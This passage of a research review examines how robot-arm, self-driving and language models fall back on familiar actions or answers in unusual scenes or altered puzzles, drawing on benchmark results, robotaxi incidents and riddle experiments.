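In follow-up tests, adding distracting objects reduced success only slightly for five of the models, while moving the target reduced it a lot. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the target usually stands rather than what it is. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero and the arm tended to carry out the original task. With no instruction at all, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite as it had with the original instructions.

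### When the scene gives away the instruction

A policy can do without the instruction if each scene in its data goes with only one task. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left-hand side is the amount of information the instruction ℓ and the action a share, given the scene v. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction, given the scene. If a scene with a cabinet always comes with the instruction to open it, the right-hand side is zero, and the instruction gives the policy no information beyond what is in the scene.

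To test this, they trained one model with instructions and another on images alone. The success rates on LIBERO were:

| Suite | With instructions | Images alone |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The ten tasks in the Goal suite share the same scene, so a policy without instructions can do little better than pick one of the ten at random. On the 24-task RoboCasa benchmark, the model trained on images alone succeeded 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.8 percent for the model with instructions.

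These results show that the benchmarks rarely require a policy to use the instruction, but they don't show that a policy trained with instructions ignores them. Lian and colleagues also trained a model on images alone from two large sets of real-robot recordings. It fitted those recordings reasonably well but almost never succeeded in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different. Their ordinary model with instructions reached a 55.2 percent success rate there. They raised this to 66.5 percent by adding a term to the training objective that favors actions that reveal more about the instruction than the scene alone does.

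### Where the gripper closes

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues looked more closely at what policies do when they fail. They recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows what the arm was reaching for even when the task failed later.

The first test swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. In 796 of 800 trials with five of the six models, the gripper closed where the requested object had stood in the demonstrations. It never closed on the object itself. The sixth model, π0.5, went to the old position in 121 of 200 trials and to the moved object in 42.

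This test can't show whether the arm was following the scene or the instruction, because both lead to the same spot. The researchers therefore kept the scene from one task but asked for a different object in it, choosing cases where that object was not where it had been in its own training task. The gripper could then go to the correct spot for the scene's original task, the requested object's position in its own training task, or the object's actual position.

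| Model | Trials | Spot from the scene's original task | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

Zhang and colleagues call the first pattern a scene shortcut, because the arm makes the movement that usually goes with the scene, regardless of the instruction. The second is an instruction shortcut, because the arm responds to the instruction by moving to a location learned in training. The π models respond to language, but they move the arm to where the object used to be.

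This experiment provides some of the best evidence for default errors in any learned policy. Its design fixed both reference situations in advance and made other mistakes possible, but the gripper closed somewhere else in only 17 of 1,000 trials.

### Two routes from instruction to action

A model may go to the wrong place even when it can locate the object. These models are transformers, which divide an image into patches and an instruction into pieces of words. A mechanism called attention controls how much information each piece draws from the others. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the object's name attended to the patches that showed the moved object. This was 6.4 times the average over the image in π0.5, and between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average in the four other models they measured.

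So π0.5 apparently located the object but still usually reached for the old place. The instruction can affect its actions by two routes. On the image route, the image patches take in information from the instruction, and the part of the network that generates actions then uses the patches. On the direct route, that part uses the instruction itself. The researchers blocked each route in turn and repeated the test with swapped objects, with 200 trials per condition.

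| Version of π0.5 | Closed on moved object | Closed at training place | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route blocked | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both blocked | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The first column uses a stricter count than the 42 above. In two of the five tasks, the moved object ended up at a location used in training for another task, so the arm might have reached it by repeating a training movement. The researchers excluded those grasps from the first column but not from the last, which is why the last can be higher.

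Blocking the direct route made π0.5 reach the moved object more than twice as often, while blocking the image route stopped it from ever reaching the object. The model was therefore already using the object's new location, but the direct route often overrode this information. In a further test, the researchers blocked the image route and gave the direct route an instruction for a different object. The gripper then went to where that object had been during training in all 50 trials, compared with 30 when the direct route received no instruction.

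In the original scenes, π0.5 still closed on the right object in 199 of 200 trials without the direct route, and in 213 of 250 without the image route. Either route is usually enough when every object is where it was in training, so success on the training tasks does little to make the model rely on one rather than the other.

The explanation doesn't extend to the older π0, which still went to the training place in 198 of 200 trials when its direct route was blocked. Even in π0.5, blocking the route doesn't completely separate the two influences, because the processed instruction already contains some information from the image when the action part uses it. All the experiments were in simulation and used one type of arm.

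### Strengthening the image route

Zhang and colleagues turned this result into a correction called Pathway-Separated Guidance, which needs no further training. The π0.5 model generates actions by flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network predicts a velocity v that carries random noise toward a sequence of actions. At every step, the method also computes the velocity with each route blocked. Subtracting these from v gives the effect of the image route, v_g, and of the direct route, v_d. The arm then follows

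v + a·v_g − b·v_d.

They set a to 5 and b to 1, which greatly amplifies the image route and removes the effect of the direct route. For v_g, they block only the route from the object names to the main camera's image.

On the Object suite with swapped positions, π0.5 reached the right object in 52.6 percent of trials, up from 22.0 percent, and its success rate rose from 16.6 to 40.8 percent. On the original LIBERO tasks, success fell slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 percent. The researchers chose a and b using some of the test tasks and starting positions. In trials that shared neither, success rose from 13.9 to 28.2 percent, so part of the larger gain may come from that overlap.

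A competing method strengthens both routes at once by strengthening the effect of the whole instruction. It left success on these tasks at 16.4 percent. For the alphabet soup, it reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been.

Guidance can only help the robot reach objects that the model has already located. It added no correct reaches for the barbecue sauce, where the model's attention from the name did not fall on the right bottle. On π0, guidance produced 6 correct reaches in 500 trials.

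Zhang and colleagues also placed ten objects at different distances from their training positions. The unmodified π0.5 reached the object in 179 of 200 trials when it had been moved by less than 20 cm, 16 of 143 at 20 to 30 cm, and none of 246 beyond that. This decline is consistent with the strongest claim in the first section, that the pull toward the default grows as a scene becomes more atypical, but the counts don't show where the gripper went when it missed. The decline may also have a simpler cause. The action part attends more strongly to an object when the gripper is close to it, so an arm heading for the old position may correct its course toward a nearby object but not toward one half a table away.

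### Instructions that select a familiar movement

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (September 2026) had already drawn a similar conclusion about π0.5. It labels what the arm did in 381 trials with a changed scene or instruction. The arm carried out the original task in 52 percent of them and another task from its training in 15 percent. Including a few trials in which it mixed familiar movements, it repeated movements from training in 69 percent. It did what the change required, or nearly so, in 27 percent, and moved without any recognizable plan in 4 percent. GR00T-N1.7, a model with a different architecture, repeated movements from training in 73 percent of its trials, did what the change required, or nearly so, in 14 percent, and moved without any recognizable plan in 13 percent.

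Some changes to the scene left the familiar movement valid. Excluding those trials, 87 percent of π0.5's behavior was familiar. A second person independently labeled 117 of the trials and agreed in 91 percent of them on whether the behavior was familiar.

When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, the arm usually followed it. This means the arm was not replaying fixed coordinates, unlike the cup-grasping policy, which nearly did. The researchers then swapped the target with another object and moved that object by 10 cm. In all nine trials, the arm followed the wrong object to its new position and picked it up. The researchers call this failure instruction-action binding, in which the instruction selects a familiar kind of movement and vision adjusts how the arm carries it out.

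To check that an internal state controls the selection, the researchers replaced the part of π0.5's state that represents the scene and instruction with the same part from a different task. The gripper then ended nearer to the other task's object than to the original one in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. But the robot never completed the other task, perhaps because the replaced state also contained a fixed image of a different scene.

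In both accounts, instructions lead the π models to familiar places. Zhang and colleagues add that π0.5 also carries information about the object's actual position, and that this information can guide the arm when they weaken the competing route. They also show that binding is not universal, since three of their six models hardly responded to the instruction.

According to the binding account, policies repeat training movements because of the data. If all demonstrations for an instruction follow much the same path, a policy can learn the path from the instruction without learning how it depends on the scene. More demonstrations of the same kind shouldn't help. Consistent with this, when the researchers increased the share of the original data used from 25 to 100 percent, success with swapped objects or changed tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the original tasks.

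Demonstrations that break the link between an instruction and a single movement did help. The researchers mirrored or shifted the training scenes so that the same instruction required a different movement, then trained on each original together with its altered version. Average success with swapped objects rose from 36 to 59 percent. They also compared 400 demonstrations in one layout with 400 spread over four layouts on a real robot arm. At positions that neither set contained, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials after training on one layout and in 30 after training on four. Success rose to 35 when they also trained on matching demonstrations in pairs.

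The policy must also be able to tell the scenes apart. In an early version, mirroring the scenes front to back changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the Object suite's original tasks fell from 94 to 24 percent.

### How far newer models escape the pattern

π0.5 does more than repeat its training movements. It sometimes reaches moved objects, follows small shifts, and can often complete the task at a new position once its direct route is blocked. But it still returns to the training place more often than it reaches a swapped object, so the pattern is weaker in newer models but still present.

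Guo and colleagues report a 99.6 percent success rate for the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra on only one *LIBERO-Plus* task, the mug-and-microwave task. The test varied the camera viewpoint and the robot's starting pose but left objects in their usual places.

The result still matters, because those two changes were the most damaging in Fei and colleagues' tests, and Astra already did well before any corrections. Unlike the other models, Astra outputs a target position for the gripper as text, and a separate program moves the arm there. Guo and colleagues did not fine-tune it on demonstrations of the task, which would have given it a narrow set of movements to repeat. But it isn't reliable at manipulation in general. In another benchmark, it never attached a camera to a tripod until it received corrections, and then it succeeded half the time. Running Astra on the scenes with swapped objects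 would show whether it has the same weakness as the π models.

### Atypical scenes with little at stake

A carton of orange juice in a new place is atypical only because it was always somewhere else in the demonstrations. People move things around a real kitchen every day, and it is easy to record more positions, as the experiment with four layouts shows. Recording enough real emergencies on the road is much harder.

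The stakes in these trials are also low. If the arm picks up the butter instead of the soup, the trial fails and the simulator resets. Grasping can be critical by Ciftci and colleagues' definition, but their formula would give the same result for a carton of juice and a bottle of medicine if the chance of completing the task were the same.

The experiments support the claim that policies wrongly repeat typical actions in unusual scenes, but they don't test whether policies also do so when a mistake would cause serious harm. Policies might act differently in dangerous scenes, because those scenes might contain strong cues and the demonstrations might show people slowing down or stopping in response. To test this, researchers could place a realistic model of a human hand where the carton usually stands and record whether the gripper still closes there.

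## Driving in rare scenarios

Dangerous road scenes are rare and too risky to stage in traffic, so researchers mostly test driving policies on recordings or in simulators. How these tests score a policy's plan strongly affects whether they reveal a policy that drives as if the scene were ordinary.

### Scoring a plan in a rare scene

WOD-E2E is a Waymo dataset of situations that make up less than 0.03 percent of driving. It contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, which Xu and colleagues sorted into 11 types, such as construction, cut-ins and foreign object debris. A policy receives images from eight cameras, the car's motion over the past four seconds and a command to go straight, left or right, then plans the next five seconds.

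The usual open-loop score is the average distance between the plan and the path the car actually took. Suppose that at 30 km/h the recorded driver moved 1.5 meters to the side to pass a mattress, then kept going. A plan that follows the default of holding lane and speed hits the mattress, but it is never more than 1.5 meters from the recorded path. A plan that brakes at 4 m/s² stops safely after about 9 meters, but it averages about 13 meters from the recorded path over five seconds. The plan that hits the mattress therefore scores far better than the one that stops safely.

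Xu and colleagues designed the rater feedback score to avoid this. For each scene, human raters choose three different paths and score them from 0 to 10. They deduct two points for each violation of safety, traffic law or timely reaction, one point for needless braking or inefficiency, and more if several faults coincide. At least one path must score 6 or higher, the minimum for a safe and feasible drive. A model's plan then earns

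s · 0.1^max(m − 1, 0),

where s is the raters' score for a path, and m is the plan's distance from that path divided by a tolerance. The metric computes this ratio separately along the road and across it and uses the larger one. Within the tolerance, the plan gets the full score s. At twice the tolerance, it gets a tenth of that.

The tolerances grow with speed. At 30 km/h, they are about 0.9 meters sideways and 3.4 meters lengthwise after three seconds, and 1.5 and 6.2 meters after five seconds. The metric uses the best-matching path, averages the results for three and five seconds, and raises any score below 4 to 4. Waymo ranks entries by their average score across the 11 scenario types.

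A plan that stops before the mattress now gets full marks if one of the three rated paths also stops there. If none does, the plan's score can still drop to 4. The metric can also reward a plan that wrongly drives on as usual, because it checks the car's position at only two moments. Suppose raters give 10 to a path that is 1.5 meters to the side after three seconds and back in its lane after five, and 4 to driving straight on. A plan that drives straight into the mattress gets 4 at three seconds and 10 at five, for an average of 7.

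The choice of the scored moment also helps policies that don't react to the scene. Raters pick the earliest frame in which the critical event is visible, but they are told to make sure the car has already begun to respond. The policy's input includes that recent motion, so a policy can do fairly well by continuing a maneuver that someone else started, much like the copying policies described earlier. In their work on *LEAD*, Nguyen and colleagues report that a small network given only the car's own state, without any images, scores 7.31 on the validation data, 0.79 points below the human drivers' 8.10. Their camera-based policy scores 7.51, or 7.76 after additional training on simulated images.

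### Current scores

The best published score on the hidden test set is 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). Its system adjusts how strongly a driving model's written reasoning influences the path while the model is generating that path. The previous best was 8.079, from *DriveMA* (2026). *NativeDrive* (2026) reached 7.86, the highest score among the methods it lists that don't use reinforcement learning. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboard remains open.

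*DriveMA* also lists results for four earlier planners. "Spotlight" is a category of specially selected difficult scenes. The distance is the average over five seconds.

| Planner | Rater score, all scenes | Rater score, Spotlight | Distance from recorded path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | 7.543 | 6.670 | 2.81 m |
| DiffusionLTF | 7.717 | 6.414 | 2.89 m |
| UniPlan | 7.780 | 6.654 | 2.99 m |
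| FROST-Drive | 7.856 | 7.094 | 3.57 m |

Of these four planners, those that do best by raters' judgments are farthest from the recorded path. Across 19 submissions, Xu and colleagues found that the two measures agreed only weakly. All four planners do worse on Spotlight scenes than overall, as does the smaller *DriveMA* model (7.251 versus 8.060).

These results show that errors increase in harder scenes, but not that the models default to typical driving. Xu and colleagues show one plan that goes straight where every rated path turns right, which looks like a default, and another that turns right where every rated path turns left. Both plans score 4, so the score does not distinguish a default from another kind of error. Average scores can also hide how errors are distributed. A model that scores 9 in 83 percent of scenes and 4 in the rest has about the same average as one that scores 8.1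 everywhere, but it is much more dangerous.

### When a model's plan contradicts its reasoning

Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they produce a path, so researchers can check whether a model that described a hazard correctly also planned for it. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) ran this check on KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of 1,000 nine-second scenarios they recorded in southwestern Germany. The scenarios include road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at over 100 km/h.

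A small language model classifies the steering and acceleration described in the reasoning, once for the first three seconds and once for the last two. The researchers then compare these four actions with the planned path. Across the ten models they tested, all four matched in only 3 to 50 percent of scenarios. The mismatch persisted when they asked general-purpose models to reason in Spanish or Chinese.

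In one example, a model's text describes a closure on the right side of its lane and a plan to slow down and steer slightly left, but its path goes straight on at the same speed. This is a default error, and the text shows that the model had detected the obstruction. Wagner and colleagues don't report how many of the mismatches were of this kind, and they also count a model as inconsistent if it writes "continue" and then brakes. They have no matching measurement for ordinary scenes, so the figures don't show that rarity causes the mismatch.

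To find out whether the stated actions or the planned path was usually better, they used a simple model of vehicle motion to turn the stated actions into a path. They then scored both paths from 0 to 10 by comparing them with reference paths that showed a car driving well, driving at the wrong speed, ignoring an instruction, leaving the road or crashing. For eight of the ten models, the stated actions scored better on average. With ties excluded, AutoVLA's stated actions scored better in 86 percent of disagreements. The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, the two best planners in the test. Alpamayo 2 matched its own reasoning in 14 percent of scenarios, and its stated actions scored better in 38 percent of disagreements.

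The written reasoning apparently has little influence on the path. When the researchers removed it, the scores of the four driving-specific models barely changed. When they made the Alpamayo models' reasoning nonsensical, the paths remained mostly sensible. A correct description of a hazard is therefore weak evidence that the car will avoid it.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models handle rare scenes better than other end-to-end models. This holds for most of the reasoning models they tested, but AutoVLA scored 3.13, less than the older planner UniAD at 3.29. Alpamayo 2 scored highest, at 5.06. Even the human driver's actions scored only 5.93 when passed through the simple motion model, so 5.06 is closer to the practical maximum than it sounds.

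Two of the smaller models, Molmo2-ER and Cosmos-Reason2, often gave a copy of the car's past path as its future path. The researchers replaced these answers with a path of constant speed and direction. Those models' scores therefore partly reflect the replacement path, which is also a typical action.

### Difficult scenarios that are common in training

Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) divide driving between two models in *SteerVLA*. One looks at the scene, reasons about the other road users and writes a detailed instruction, such as to slow down and move slightly left. The other turns the instruction into a path. They tested the system in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA, and selected 11 kinds of scenario, covering 80 of the routes, as a long-tail subset.

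On that subset, *SteerVLA* had an average driving score of 91.91, compared with 83.87 for SimLingo, the strongest earlier system in the comparison. More than half of the gain came from construction zones, where the score rose from 62.66 to 96.50. Most of the rest came from traffic accidents and blocked intersections. *SteerVLA* did slightly worse with jaywalking pedestrians, scoring 95 compared with SimLingo's 100.

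The subset is not much harder than the full benchmark. SimLingo scored 85.94 on all the routes, and *SteerVLA* scored 90.71, slightly less than on the subset. Jaywalkers and construction zones may be rare on real roads, but CARLA's standard scenarios include them, and developers can train policies on them as often as they like. The subset therefore tests difficult maneuvers more than unfamiliar situations.

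Gao and colleagues do not classify the errors as default errors. In one case, both systems decided to slow down for a vehicle blocking the lane, but SimLingo braked too late and hit it. *SteerVLA* sometimes failed because its single front camera did not capture vehicles approaching from the side or behind. It also recovered poorly from its own mistakes, such as changing lanes too early. The simulation pauses for the 2.51 seconds the system needs to compute a plan, whereas a real car at 30 km/h would travel 21 meters in that time.

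### Paired routes with one change

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) comes much closer to measuring default errors. It tests policies in CARLA on 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario, and the other has the same road and traffic with one deliberate change. For example, the obstacle is an unfamiliar object, an animal crosses instead of a pedestrian, or trucks block both lanes instead of one. Policies are not allowed to train on the changed scenarios. The table shows the share of routes that each system completed successfully.

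| System | Standard route | Changed route |
|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The expert has direct access to the simulator's internal state, and the researchers extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. Its success shows that the changed routes are solvable.

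The effect depended strongly on what the change required of the car. The researchers combined driving score and success rate into one number, which fell by an average of 53.6 percent when the car needed an unfamiliar kind of behavior, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. The number fell by 33.6 percent when the car had to steer around something that looked unfamiliar, but only by 7.2 percent when it had to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar. When the change was irrelevant, such as a crowd standing on the sidewalk, most policies did nearly as well as before. The policies coped best when a familiar response was still correct, as one would expect if they tend to repeat familiar responses, although the groups also differ in difficulty.

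The blocked road gives the clearest examples. In one case, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed, and crashed into it. PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop, 69.5 percent, even though it receives the exact positions of all objects and doesn't need to recognize them in images. When a wall blocked the road, all four learned systems went from almost perfect scores to zero. Four of the five walls showed a photograph of a road, which SimLingo treated as a continuation of the street. TransFuser++ failed too, even though it has a laser scanner that measures distances as well as cameras, so the photographs may not fully explain the failures.

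Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that policies in unfamiliar situations typically fall back on lane-following instead of stopping or waiting. The paired design supports this, but they don't count how many failures fit the description, and some clearly don't:

- SimLingo tried to change lanes in front of one wall and crashed.
- With a group of pedestrians walking in its lane, SimLingo planned to slow down but still collided in 87 percent of runs. Its text often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there.
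- With stickers or snow on a stop sign, SimLingo's stop violations rose from 6 to 33 percent of runs. It had recognized the signs but stopped too far before the line.
- PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox on the center line that was not in its way. The mailbox stood about where a traffic cone would stand at a construction site.

The last case, like PlanT 2.0's swerve for a construction site in the opposite lane, is a default error only if the typical site is one that blocks the car's own lane. The tests also confirmed that the planner depends on cones in closed-loop driving, where its score fell from 100 to 0 when they were removed from a construction site. TransFuser++ depended on the warning sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it.

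Defaulting to the typical case can also be harmless. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often perceived a car parked at an unusual angle as facing the usual direction, but still steered around it.

### From short routes to long ones

Long routes give a policy more chances to encounter a situation it can't handle. Nguyen and colleagues measured the driving score of their TransFuser v6 policy on three sets of CARLA routes.

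| Routes | Approximate length | TransFuser v6 | Rule-based expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | 150 m | 95 | 97 |
| Longest6 v2 | 2 km | 62 | 73 |
| Town13, not used in training | 12.4 km | 3.5 | 36 |

Much of this fall occurs because the driving score's penalties for infractions compound with distance. If each infraction multiplies the score by 0.7, a car that commits one every 2 km would score 70 on a 2 km route and about 11 on a 12.4 km route, although it drives equally well on both. The expert's score also falls steeply.

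But route length doesn't fully explain the low scores. Nguyen and colleagues also use a score that adjusts the penalty for distance, and on Town13 the expert got 58.5 and the policy 4.0. When the training data included Town13, the policy got 14.7, so unfamiliar surroundings account for part of its poor result. The ranking of policies also changes with route length. HiP-AD scored 86.8 on Bench2Drive, slightly ahead of SimLingo at 85.1, but on the longer routes of Longest6 v2 it scored 7 and SimLingo 22. All these scores measure infractions and unfinished routes, so they don't show whether a policy did what would have been right in a more typical scene.

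### The target-point shortcut

One error on these routes does come from a known default, which is to steer toward the next target point. These points lie in the middle of the lane, about 30 meters apart on average. Jaeger and colleagues found that a car steers toward the nearest one when it has drifted off course.

Researchers trained one version of the TransFuser policy with target points and another with only commands such as "turn right". The version with commands strayed from its route 0.86 times per kilometer and completed 56 percent of its routes on average. The version with target points never strayed and completed 84 percent. The researchers then forced cars out of their lanes. When a target point was nearby, the planned path led back to the middle of the lane, where the scene again resembled the training data. This shortcut of steering toward target points periodically corrected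 the drift that usually makes the errors of cloned policies compound.

Steering straight toward the next point can be dangerous when that point is far away. If it lies beyond a bend, the car cuts the corner, and in the researchers' examples it heads into the opposite lane. TransFuser's own map of the road was fairly accurate in such a scene, but its path didn't follow the map.

Jaeger and colleagues traced this to a step that averages the network's features over the whole scene, which discards information about where things are. Replacing it with an attention mechanism that keeps this information cut collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometer. Adding training images from shifted and rotated camera positions reduced the rate to 0.10.

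That did not fully remove the shortcut, as Nguyen and colleagues showed in their work on a later version. They blame a small component near the end of the network, which received the target point after most of the scene processing was done. This component affected the steering but not the speed, so a car that had left its route could turn sharply toward the point without slowing down for the turn. The change to the network described earlier was the removal of this component.

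The shortcut is a default error only when it makes the car drive wrongly. Neither group counted how often it helped and how often it did harm. Like the inertia problem, in which a stopped car stays stopped, the shortcut comes from a cue that was reliable in the recordings.

### Incidents on public roads

Robotaxis provide evidence from real traffic, but most combine learned components with programmed rules, and companies disclose little about which component made a given decision.

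The best-documented case is the Cruise crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but also hit her before stopping. The Cruise car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 meters, at up to 12 km/h. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

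Pulling over after a minor side impact makes sense because it clears the lane, but the Cruise car wrongly made this default response with a person underneath it, with terrible consequences. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and attributed the fault to the collision detection subsystem, which could make the car pull over when it should have stayed put. This suggests that a programmed response followed from a wrong classification, so the incident does not show that a learned policy chose the typical action. It is unclear from the recall whether the classifier was learned.

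Two crashes in Phoenix in December 2023 point more directly to prediction, a task for which Waymo has published learned models. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backward, angled across two lanes, when a Waymo car hit the pickup. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit it too. Waymo said its software had predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because the pickup and the tow truck were persistently oriented in different directions. The software may have expected the pickup to move the way it was facing, as vehicles normally do, but Waymo did not say so. The fact that two cars made the same mistake shows that the error was repeatable rather than random.

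In 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. In Atlanta, one car stopped and then drove around a bus while students were getting off, which led to a federal investigation. Waymo said the bus partly blocked a driveway that the car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible to the car from there. Austin's school district reported 19 violations that school year, including several after Waymo updated its software. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025.

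Driving around a stationary vehicle is often right, so these errors resemble default behavior. But stopped school buses are a high-stakes situation that occurs every school day, so rarity is a less convincing explanation here than for the towed pickup. Waymo describes its system as large learned models combined with a separate layer that checks their plans, and the recall doesn't establish which of them failed. Waymo cars also made the opposite error that same month, when many stopped and blocked traffic during a power outage in San Francisco.

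### Crash rates compared with human drivers

These incidents are weak evidence of how safe the cars are overall. In a 2025 study, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo ran the study itself, and the results depend on how well the human estimates match the roads and times at which the robotaxis drove. Still, the differences are large, and the cars were not more dangerous overall than human drivers, despite any default errors they make.

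A system with such totals can still fail seriously in very rare situations. Cruise estimated that, without a software change, a crash like the one in San Francisco could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, one would expect about 0.6 to 6 such crashes in the 56.7 million miles that Kusano and colleagues studied. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison over that distance. American drivers have roughly 1.26 fatalities per 100 million miles, or about 0.7 per 56.7 million. Nor can one tell from a low crash rate whether the learned part of a hybrid system reacts well to rare situations or whether other safeguards catch its errors. To distinguish the two, a company would have to publish how often its checking layer overrides the learned plan and what the car would have done otherwise.

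## Language models that give familiar answers to altered questions

A language model is also a policy, since it maps the text it receives to a probability distribution over what to write next. Researchers can test it for default errors more easily than they can test a car. They change a detail in a well-known puzzle so that the usual answer becomes wrong, then see whether the model still gives that answer. They know the default answer in advance from the original puzzle, and the model has no camera image to misread. They can also check whether the model solves the original and whether it has memorized the text.

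An altered puzzle, like the construction site without cones, is a rare situation that looks familiar except for one decisive change. The suspected cause of the familiar answers is text that the model saw many times in training. This differs from reinforcement learning, which can narrow a model's answers, and from fine-tuning, which can set a default for unfamiliar questions.

### A Monty Hall problem in which switching is wrong

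In the original Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. The first choice is right a third of the time, so switching wins two-thirds of the time.

*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) changes the Monty Hall problem so that the contestant should stay with the first door instead of switching. Two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants one particular sheep, whose billionaire owner would pay a great deal to get it back. The host can't tell the two sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens one of the other two that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do. The contestant sees that it is the ordinary sheep.

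| Behind the contestant's door | Probability | Chance that the host then shows the ordinary sheep | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The products add up to 1/2, so when the host shows the ordinary sheep, the probability that the valuable one is behind the contestant's own door is 1/3 ÷ 1/2, or 2/3. The contestant should therefore stay.

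Several models gave the familiar answer, "switch". The prompt also offered "equivalent", which was wrong too. But one puzzle is weak evidence of how common such errors are.

Avena and colleagues also tested 16 model configurations, half of them with step-by-step reasoning, on 50 textbook exercises and 20 counterintuitive problems. They averaged 0.96 on the exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems. This gap doesn't measure default errors, because the researchers chose the counterintuitive problems to be misleading and a model can get them wrong in many ways.

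### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, ran a larger test with matched pairs, made by collecting 30 riddles and changing a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday and leaves three days later, also on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday.

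Nine models answered every question ten times. They averaged 84.9 percent on the real riddles and 50.7 percent on the lookalikes. Looking for a trick caused 90.8 percent of their errors on the lookalikes. That category is broader than default errors in the strict sense, because it includes any clever reinterpretation, not just the original riddle's answer.

The researchers also tested 100 adults, each on three riddles and three lookalikes. Unlike the models, the adults did better on the lookalikes, scoring 80.5 percent on them and 50.5 percent on the riddles. People also have a default, which is to take questions literally, and it accounted for 57.6 percent of their errors on the real riddles. Most questions that people hear are literal, whereas text that reads like a famous riddle usually is one. Whether the riddle or the lookalike counts as atypical therefore depends on whether it is judged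 against people's experience or the models'.

To test for memorization, the researchers gave each model the first 40 percent of a riddle's words and asked it to reproduce the rest word for word. The better a model could recall a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the lookalike. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of success by 1.43 on the riddle and by 0.76 on the lookalike. With that increase, a model that had an even chance on both would have about a 59 percent chance of solving the riddle and a 43 percent chance of solving the lookalike.

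| Model | Riddles recalled almost word for word | Correct on riddles | Correct on lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

Memorization doesn't make the error inevitable, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved far more lookalikes. The study also tested only quick answers. No model used a thinking mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering, and the prompt asked for a single answer with a one-sentence explanation.

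### Keeping the logic and changing the wording

A model might fail an altered puzzle because it can't solve the new problem, whether or not the wording is familiar. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation with a control in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They made 97 well-known puzzles trivial with a small edit to each and called the results "unpuzzles".

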